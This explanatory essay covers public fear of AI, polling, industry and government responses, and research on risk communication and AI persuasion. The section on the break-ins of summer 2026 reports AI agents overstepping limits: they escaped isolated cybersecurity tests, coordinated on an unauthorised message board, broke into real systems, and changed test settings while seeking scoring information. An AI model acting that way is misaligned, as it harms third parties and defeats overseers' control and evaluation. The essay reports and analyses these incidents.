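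AI isn't yet a partisan issue the way climate change is. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. However, Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast, so the kind of split Kahan describes may be starting.

### Worried users in rich countries

Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries, and people reported more positive than negative feelings about AI in all of them except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, adds that people in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were also among the most worried. Many people in these rich countries use AI every day, and Gallup calls the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West".

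People who use AI often tend to trust it more and worry less, but a country with more frequent users can still be more worried overall. Suppose 60% of people in a rich country use AI often, and 40% of these users and 60% of everyone else are worried. In a poorer country, only 30% use it often, and 20% of these users and 30% of everyone else are worried. Frequent users are less worried than other people in both countries, yet 48% of people in the rich country are worried, compared with 27% in the poorer one.

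Something other than AI use must therefore make people in the rich country more worried. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup suggests that people who are already stressed may carry that feeling over to AI. This is plausible for Palestine but less obviously so for New Zealand. People with comfortable office jobs may also feel they have more to lose. Gallup's survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that using AI makes people less worried, since people who already trust AI may use it more.

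### What people fear, and what specialists fear

Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. Asking Theusch only whether he was "concerned about AI" would not have shown that he had two very different fears.

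Worries about work and family are common in Europe as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Fifty-seven percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In discussion groups, people worried about respect and being replaceable as well as their wages. But when the researchers asked people to name important problems unprompted, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

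Specialists share some of these fears. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information. The figure was 73% both for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. All three involve humans misusing AI, which most Americans say worries them more. The two groups disagree about jobs. In a survey that Pew published in 2025, 64% of the American public but only 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

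Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 10% when the question specified humans losing control of AI. Only about 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Still, the survey makes it hard to argue that the public invented its fear of extinction or got it only from films.

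### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the test was scored. OpenAI later disclosed that five agents had also run commands on the company's own research computers and changed the test's settings.

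Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its models were also taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic called this behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also got into real companies' systems during tests.

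Sceptics think these stories are about careless companies. The developers were testing for hacking, so it is unsurprising that they found it. At OpenAI, as Mitchell pointed out, staff had also turned off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet. An ordinary computer virus can also escape from a laboratory, and nobody concludes that it has a will of its own. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, instead stressed that models had hacked into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this".

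Worried researchers describe a catastrophe that requires a capable system pursuing a goal by means nobody intended, and developers who fail to contain it. The break-ins were small examples of both. The sceptics are right that nothing in the break-ins suggests hostility towards people, but such a catastrophe doesn't require it. The break-ins are weaker evidence about whether future systems could resist a serious effort to shut them down, because nobody reports that these agents resisted one.

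It is hard to show that the public's fear is out of proportion. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade implies an expected toll of 80 million deaths a year, more than now occur from all causes. A critic who calls the fear technophobia has to defend a much lower estimate, not just point out that the danger is uncertain.

The public's demands are also fairly mild. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under such rules, though the risks from their products are much smaller than the ones Hubinger describes. Someone who thought disaster was quite unlikely could still sensibly support these standards.

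### The alarm from inside the industry

The September alarm began with AI company employees. In late July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,300 eventually signed the request. On 7 September Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there, publicly agreed with much of what he said. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

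Five days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay. Cheng (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that Amodei's main demand was for developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, and democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly supported him.

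*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other.

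Other executives disagreed. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should make its own models safe and already had good reason to, because it would be liable for any harm. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said, "we don't need any new laws". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful American companies write the rules for everyone. That worry is reasonable if companies agree on the rules among themselves, but not if a legislature makes them.

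So far the alarm has led to more promises than restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, warned that such arrangements remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the details are public. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, but OpenAI said it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

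Public fear didn't start any of this, which is consistent with critics' accusation that the industry spreads fear for profit. Fear could still turn the companies' promises into law, but in mid-September *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) described President Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that experts feared the chance to regulate was slipping away as the November elections approached. Trump said he resisted a slowdown because of competition with China. The federal government was not doing what many voters wanted on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was a high priority for AI policy.

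### Votes against data centres

Voters got their way on a different issue, data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about them. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count, reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. According to the news site Capital B, opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution.

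Local opposition to data centres had been growing for some time. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. After the 2026 elections, Reuters listed a possible slowdown in data-centre construction among the worries behind a sharp fall in AI companies' shares.

These measures target local harms rather than catastrophic risk, so it would be unfair to call them a misdirected response to the danger of extinction. Someone who doesn't want to pay more for electricity so that a technology company can expand is pursuing an ordinary interest, and this is the kind of dispute Juma described.

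The votes might still slow AI by accident. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that governments could promote a slowdown by limiting data centres' access to electricity and water. But a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another or abroad. To affect the pace of AI, the restrictions would have to cover most of the places with enough electricity, and even then they would slow a hospital's AI system as much as an experiment in self-improvement. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would do more to reduce catastrophic risk and interfere less with other uses of AI.

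### Safety laws, a lawsuit and a compact

Two American states, California and New York, have laws aimed at catastrophic AI risks. California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York followed with a similar law in December 2025. Both laws mostly require disclosure, and neither can stop a company from training a dangerous model.

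Public fear was at most a background influence on these laws. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice, and the law he signed drew on their report. Public support probably made it easier for him to sign, since politicians risk little by regulating a technology that most voters distrust.

A second Californian law, from October 2025, has a much clearer link to public feeling. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Parents of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots had sued the companies, and their stories received wide coverage. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for years, through every prominent warning about extinction, until those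 stories appeared in August 2025. The law targets a real harm to a small number of people and does not address catastrophic risk.

Federal efforts have mainly aimed to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate vote suggests that public distrust of AI can at least protect existing rules, though senators also had to consider states' rights.

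California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit concerns a limited harm to one company, but the alleged failure, a company's inability to contain its own AI agents, is also a step towards the catastrophe that Hubinger fears. The suit therefore bears more directly on catastrophic risk than any of the ballot measures do. It will also test Zuckerberg's claim that liability already keeps companies careful. Liability works best for disasters small enough for a company to pay for, since nobody could collect damages after a very large one. Lawsuits over early, minor failures therefore matter more than their size suggests.

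In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks, which Britain would promote as president of the G20 in 2027. The proposal targets catastrophic risk, since Burnham warned of AI that improves itself without human direction. So far it binds nobody. According to Business Quarter, Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. If the talks take a long time, the compact could delay that law, the only rules Britain can make by itself.

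Individually, these responses are better than critics of public fear would predict, because none bans AI and most address harms that actually occur. They are also weaker than defenders of public fear would hope. Despite wide public support for independent safety standards, the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, does not yet have a general requirement for them.

### Violence

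A few people have threatened or attacked those they hold responsible for AI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from someone previously linked to the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 somebody fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Later that month somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors said that the man they charged had been carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity.

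The attack on Altman's home was apparently motivated by concern about extinction, and the shooting in Indianapolis by concern about a local building. Neither reduced any danger. Killing an executive would not stop a company with thousands of employees, and would make peaceful critics easier to portray as extremists. Bostrom had listed violence by campaigners among the ways a movement to pause AI could backfire. But tens of millions of Americans say they are very concerned about AI, so a handful of attacks is very little evidence of what public fear usually leads to.

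### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics of the industry complain that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about AI's benefits. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) gives the university's account of the results.

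Reading about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried more about problems such as bias and job losses than about extinction, whatever they had read. This counts against Pinker's suggestion that people have a fixed amount of anxiety, so that worrying about an exotic danger leaves less for an ordinary one.

The experiments can't fully settle the complaint, because the warnings may take up legislators' and journalists' time even if they don't distract the public. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on biased hiring software, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Reading a few headlines also differs from hearing about extinction every day for a year. Still, anyone who claims that the warnings distract the public now needs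 evidence.

### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

A warning might leave people's other worries intact and still fail to make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction fail in this way. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to older people and Trump voters.

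They offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and they underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve very quickly. People also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and it is easier to make that connection with losing a job than with a superintelligent machine.

The results are useful but narrower than the paper's conclusion. Because people had to rank the messages against each other, one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Nobody measured whether participants later signed a petition or called a politician. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they know the practical problem well but also have a strategy to promote. They concede that people in their discussion groups rarely connected worries about their own jobs to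 politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The events of 2026 complicate the argument. The September warnings were bluntly about extinction, and within days the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown and senators from both parties proposed forms of oversight. Perhaps talk of extinction moves insiders and politicians more than the public, or perhaps the danger had come to seem less abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues make an exception for *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion because viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The break-ins, though nothing like Hiroshima, gave people a real event to think of when someone mentions AI out of control.

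Campaigners who follow the paper's advice also face the difficulty that frightened people usually ask for protection from the thing that frightened them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who mobilise over jobs and children will create demand for rules that reduce the larger risks too. But worry about chatbots and children produced a law on that subject, and a campaign about jobs might well produce retraining schemes or a tax on automation without restricting the most dangerous experiments.

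### Is a permanent ban any nearer?

In March 2023 more than 30,000 people, including prominent AI researchers, signed a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. No leading company paused. Later that year Bostrom began to worry about a "permafrost". In October 2025 another open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. By September 2026 the chief executives of two leading companies were also asking for slower progress.

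A temporary slowdown is therefore much easier to imagine than it was in 2023. A permanent ban is probably only slightly more likely than it was then, and still very unlikely. Amodei gave even a temporary international pause his highest difficulty rating, and Altman said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. Trump opposes slowing down at all. Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public in November, which few would have done if they had expected governments to close the industry permanently.

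AI has also not become as stigmatised as Bostrom feared. Few Americans are enthusiastic about it, but Huang and Zuckerberg praise it openly, and CBS found people optimistic about what it could do for science. People are also unlikely to treat a product they use every day as taboo.

Past restrictions suggest that a ban is more likely to last if it includes no provision for lifting it. The American rules on recombinant DNA were easy to relax, whereas Germany's nuclear phase-out set dates for closing reactors but none for reopening them. From Bostrom's point of view, a pause in AI would be more worrying if it had no end date and set no test that a developer could pass. It would be more worrying still if the United States and China both enforced it by controlling advanced chips, since a ban in one country alone would probably not last.

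A computer break-in that killed many people, for instance by disabling hospitals, could quickly increase support for proposals to ban advanced AI, as the Fukushima accident did for Germany's nuclear phase-out. The laws passed in the following months would matter less than whether governments relaxed them once the cause was understood and fixed.

Pollsters could look for an earlier sign by asking people who want AI companies to stop whether they would lift the ban if independent evaluators found a system safe. The 30% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop supported a halt only "until" someone can evaluate the systems' safety, but nobody knows how many of them mean it. Most American opponents of genetically modified food said they would prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits, and some opponents of AI may feel the same way. If most said they would keep the ban, and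 their numbers were growing, Bostrom's permafrost would deserve much more serious attention.

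## What reduces unwarranted fear, and what backfires

Officials trying to reduce public fear of a technology may simply want people to worry less, or they may want calibrated concern, a level of worry that matches the best evidence. Both aims have the same result if the technology is as safe as the officials believe. If it is less safe, people who worry less will take too few precautions, and they will stop trusting the officials when they find out.

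In May 1990 John Gummer, the British agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe despite "mad cow disease". In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and 178 people in Britain have died of it. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. Ministers were so anxious to prevent panic that they played down a danger nobody yet understood.

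Any method of reducing fear can be judged partly by whether it would work just as well if the danger were real. A minister who eats a burger in public can make people feel better about beef whether or not it is infected. Testing cattle and publishing every result can reassure people only if the cattle are healthy, which makes it a much safer method when the experts may be wrong.

### Why facts alone do little

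Telling people the facts may not correct a mistaken fear if they think they already know them, as many strong opponents of genetically modified food do. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed such food and how well they understood it, then gave them a quiz of 15 statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". Stronger opponents tended to score lower on the quiz but rate their own understanding higher. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy but no clear pattern for climate change, a more partisan subject.

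The quiz tested general science, so a low scorer might still know a lot about seed patents or weedkillers. But when the researchers repeated the study and asked people why they objected, 73% gave food safety or health as their main reason, and biology is relevant to that. The results suggest why a leaflet might fail, since people rarely study a subject they think they have mastered, but they don't show that ignorance causes the opposition. Asking opponents to explain how genetic modification works may be a better start, because people often become less sure they understand something when they try to explain it.

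People also interpret evidence according to what they already believe. In 2015 Brandon McFadden and Jayson Lusk published an experiment in which nearly 1,000 Americans read statements from scientific bodies that genetically modified food is safe. The share who thought it safe rose from about a third to 45%, but around one in eight thought it less safe than before. The statements therefore reassured more people than they put off, a better result than summaries of this research usually suggest.

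Facts seem to change attitudes more when they answer objections that people actually have. French researchers compared a short argument that scientists agree genetically modified organisms are safe with detailed replies to the most common arguments against them. The short argument improved attitudes somewhat, but the replies improved them much more, whether people read them all or chose among them using a simple chatbot. The people with the most negative views changed the most. They also had the most room to change, but the result still suggests that strong opponents can be persuaded. It is weaker evidence about people who object on moral grounds.

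### Telling people what scientists think

One can tell people that scientists agree about the evidence instead of explaining it. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments that did this for climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. A single message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. The average person who saw the message would therefore perceive more agreement than about 71% of those who didn't, but would believe the facts more firmly than only about 55% of them. Many people evidently accept that scientists agree without changing their own opinion.

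In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus* (2021), van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. They got better results for genetically modified food when they first taught people why scientific agreement matters and how to recognise it. The extra lesson did not clearly help with climate change.

A message about scientific consensus would be just as persuasive if the scientists were wrong, so it is only as reliable as they are. This is a minor worry for genetically modified food, which people have eaten for three decades, but a serious one for advanced AI. Researchers disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so it would be false to tell the public that experts consider AI safe or that they expect a disaster.

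Admitting uncertainty seems to do communicators little harm, at least in experiments, although officials often fear it will damage their credibility. In a meta-analysis of 43 articles, people found communicators who admitted gaps in scientific knowledge very slightly more credible, and attitudes did not change. Reporting that experts disagreed made attitudes a little more negative (by 0.12 standard deviations) but did not hurt credibility.

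### Vermont's labels

Sunstein and others argued that compulsory labels on genetically modified food would alarm shoppers by implying that something was wrong with it. In *GMO labels*, Lusk says he once agreed. This could be tested in Vermont, the only American state to put such a law into effect. From 1 July 2016, manufacturers had to print a plain statement such as "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law replaced Vermont's less than a month later, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

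*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the US before and after the labels appeared. It reports that labelling reduced opposition by 19%. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 5, show a less impressive change.

| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US |
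|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

In the simplest comparison, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points relative to concern elsewhere. The 19% comes from a model that gives Vermont its own trend and puts the drop at 0.59 points. Opposition there had been rising, so this larger estimate rests on the assumption that it would have kept rising without the labels. Yet by March 2017, opposition in Vermont and concern in the rest of the country were both almost exactly where they had been three years earlier. Part of the apparent drop may be the end of a temporary peak in early 2016. The surveys also asked different questions. Interviewers in Vermont asked whether people supported or opposed modified organisms in food, while the national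 survey asked whether they thought modified food was a health hazard. This difference matters unless answers to the two questions tend to move together, and they may not.

The Vermont data are therefore good evidence that labels did not cause alarm, but they only weakly suggest that labels calmed anyone. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* also suggests that labels do not cause alarm. In that experiment, even students who noticed the label and thought modified food was dangerous chose the product. However, the paper cites other research in which labels made people less willing to buy.

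Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, but their study could not test this. Whether or not they do, labelling has an advantage over reassuring advertisements because it doesn't involve telling people to worry less, and if modified food did turn out to be harmful, worried shoppers would already have been able to avoid it.

### How people lose trust

People who can't check a danger themselves have to decide whom to believe. In a study Slovic published in 1993, about 100 students imagined living near a nuclear power plant and rated how much each of 45 news items would change their trust in its managers. They rated bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, as changing their trust much more than good news. Slovic concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle.

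The students' reaction makes sense. Suppose an honest company never falsifies a safety record and a dishonest one falsifies one in ten. A false record proves that the company is dishonest, but a true record is only weak evidence of honesty, because the dishonest company also produces true ones 90% of the time.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views for or against it tended to interpret events to fit those views, but undecided people gave bad news more weight than good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's responses depended on both the type of news and their initial trust in the nuclear or food industry. A company with a good reputation can therefore survive some bad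 news, while good news will do little for one that people already distrust.

Trust matters less than many risk managers assume. A comparison of four European countries found that trust predicted perceived risk moderately well in Britain and Sweden but only weakly in France and Spain. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the research in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. He and George Cvetkovich had earlier found that trust was closely related to perceived risk when people knew little about a hazard but not when they felt well informed, so trust is more important for engineered viruses than for cars.

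Siegrist also warns that most of these studies are surveys, which show little about causes. People who distrust the nuclear industry may fear reactors for that reason, or they may distrust the industry because they fear reactors. A general dislike of nuclear power could also cause both, as the affect heuristic would predict. So if a company spends money on its image, people may like it better without fearing its product any less.

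In Slovic's study, one piece of good news did raise trust strongly: the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. Such a board would be useful even if the residents' worst fears were correct, because it could close a dangerous plant.

### Beyond the numbers

In 1995 Fischhoff described how organisations learn to talk about risk, mostly through failure. Engineers begin by assuming that getting the numbers right is enough. When the public remains worried, they publish the numbers, then explain what they mean. Next they point out that people already accept similar risks, and then they describe the benefits. When none of this works, they learn to treat people with respect, and eventually they make them partners in the decision. Fischhoff complained that each new organisation tends to go through the whole sequence instead of learning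 from others.

Comparing a feared risk with a familiar one is a particularly common way to make things worse. Residents who hear that living beside a reactor is safer than driving to work may think they are being told they have no right to object to a risk they didn't choose.

Fischhoff meant the later stages to add to the earlier ones. Partnership with residents is of little use if engineers have underestimated the chance of an accident.

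In the 1980s, the American risk consultant Peter Sandman summed up the problem as "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is the expected harm, and outrage is everything else that upsets people, such as having no choice or dealing with a secretive company. He advises companies to address both, including by admitting past mistakes, sharing control and giving critics credit for the improvements they forced. He and his colleagues tested part of this in 1993 with invented newspaper stories about a chemical spill. Readers given the same information about the chemical thought the spill was riskier when officials were dismissive and the neighbours were angry than when officials were open.

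That result should worry anyone who wants public concern to match the hazard, because the officials' courtesy lowered the perceived risk while the amount of the chemical stayed the same. Sandman's scheme allows for this, since he recommends increasing people's outrage when they are complacent about a serious hazard. But someone has to estimate the hazard first, and that will often be the company paying the consultant. His best advice is to share control, because residents who can inspect a site may find problems that its owner missed or hid.

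### The panel that advised reassurance

AI researchers once tried to reassure the public. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including several of the best-known researchers of the time. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen partly because the biologists had met there in 1975.

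*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel's group on long-term dangers was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of a large-scale loss of control over AI. The group suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining scientists' "overall comfort". It also wanted people to pay more attention to the promise of AI and to shorter-term problems.

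Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in a British government report, criticised the panel for not explaining its scepticism. The panel had not invited any of the researchers or members of the public who were worried, and had suggested that such worries belonged to non-experts and science fiction. Beckstead and Ord contrasted this with a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which the 29 who replied typically gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad". They warned against taking that number at face value, partly because AI researchers are not experts at forecasting, which was also true of the panel.

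In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk given about five years after the panel, Selman, one of its chairs, recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. Selman said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. The field had not predicted this advance, Selman added, and many researchers had earlier abandoned the neural networks that made it possible.

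The advice looks worse now than it did in 2014. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into real companies, and some of the people who build them now warn of extinction. This doesn't show that the panel was wrong about the most radical outcomes, since nobody has lost control of AI on a large scale. But the panel seems to have been comfortable because progress was slow. Horvitz and Selman contrasted the urgency of genetic engineering in 1975 with the "relatively graceful" progress of AI, which some researchers found disappointing. If the panel had told the public that its comfort depended on slow progress, people would have known when to start worrying again.

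Other parts of the report have aged well. It called for research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and it warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to write better malicious software. Unlike the outreach campaign, these recommendations made sense whether or not the panel was right about the danger. Horvitz also founded a longer study to continue the work, and *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that study back to the panel.

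### Chatbots that change minds

A chatbot can answer each person's own objections, which a leaflet can't. In a 2024 experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* reports that their confidence in the theory fell by 20% on average, and that about a quarter of them gave it up. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a later experiment with 955 people in which such conversations worked whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI, which suggests that the arguments matter more than who makes them.

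Results on climate change are more mixed. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* asked people for their main reservation about climate change, such as a belief that its causes are natural. Talking to a chatbot made them less convinced of that reservation, while a message about scientific consensus had no significant effect. But *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* found only small effects in two experiments with sceptics. The effects on scepticism itself were inconsistent and did not last, and doubling the length of the conversation made no difference.

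*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders. In its first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Champion debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI that had outperformed them and saw what it would have written in their place, but it was still more persuasive than they were.

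AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An expert commenting on two earlier studies for Science Media Centre Spain stressed that neither claimed that falsehoods were more persuasive, only that AI tended to become less accurate as it became more persuasive.

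A chatbot instructed to calm people could apparently do so about as well with false claims as with true ones. Much like the minister's burger, it could therefore reduce fear whether or not the fear was warranted, and somebody else would have to check what it told people.

Most of the effect also fades. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration had fallen by just over 40% after five weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. One conversation might calm someone for the week after a reactor accident, but it would probably have little effect on their view of nuclear power a year later.

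Secret persuasion doesn't seem to work well either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), some of the 3,160 participants had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had made little difference to their opinions. Presumably most people seldom raised the subject.

### Should AI calm people about AI?

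People's estimates of the danger from AI are easy to raise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard University book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance that AI developed unimpeded would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% in one evening. People who knew least about the subject changed the most. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the size of the change is uncertain. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that short readings on AI safety hardly changed the views of AI experts.

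If one evening can raise somebody's estimate of the risk from AI by 20 points, a persuasive chatbot could probably lower it by 20. Neither change would show that the new estimate was more accurate. A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory can rely on facts that historians or engineers have checked, but there is no agreed figure for AI risk that a chatbot could steer people towards.

The company that runs the chatbot also has an interest in how the chatbot answers. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI system's influence by comparing it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens hears balanced evidence, questions experts and discusses the issue. A chatbot's influence is more likely to be legitimate if its users' views shift in the same direction as the citizens' did. The researchers find differences that benefit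 the company especially worrying.

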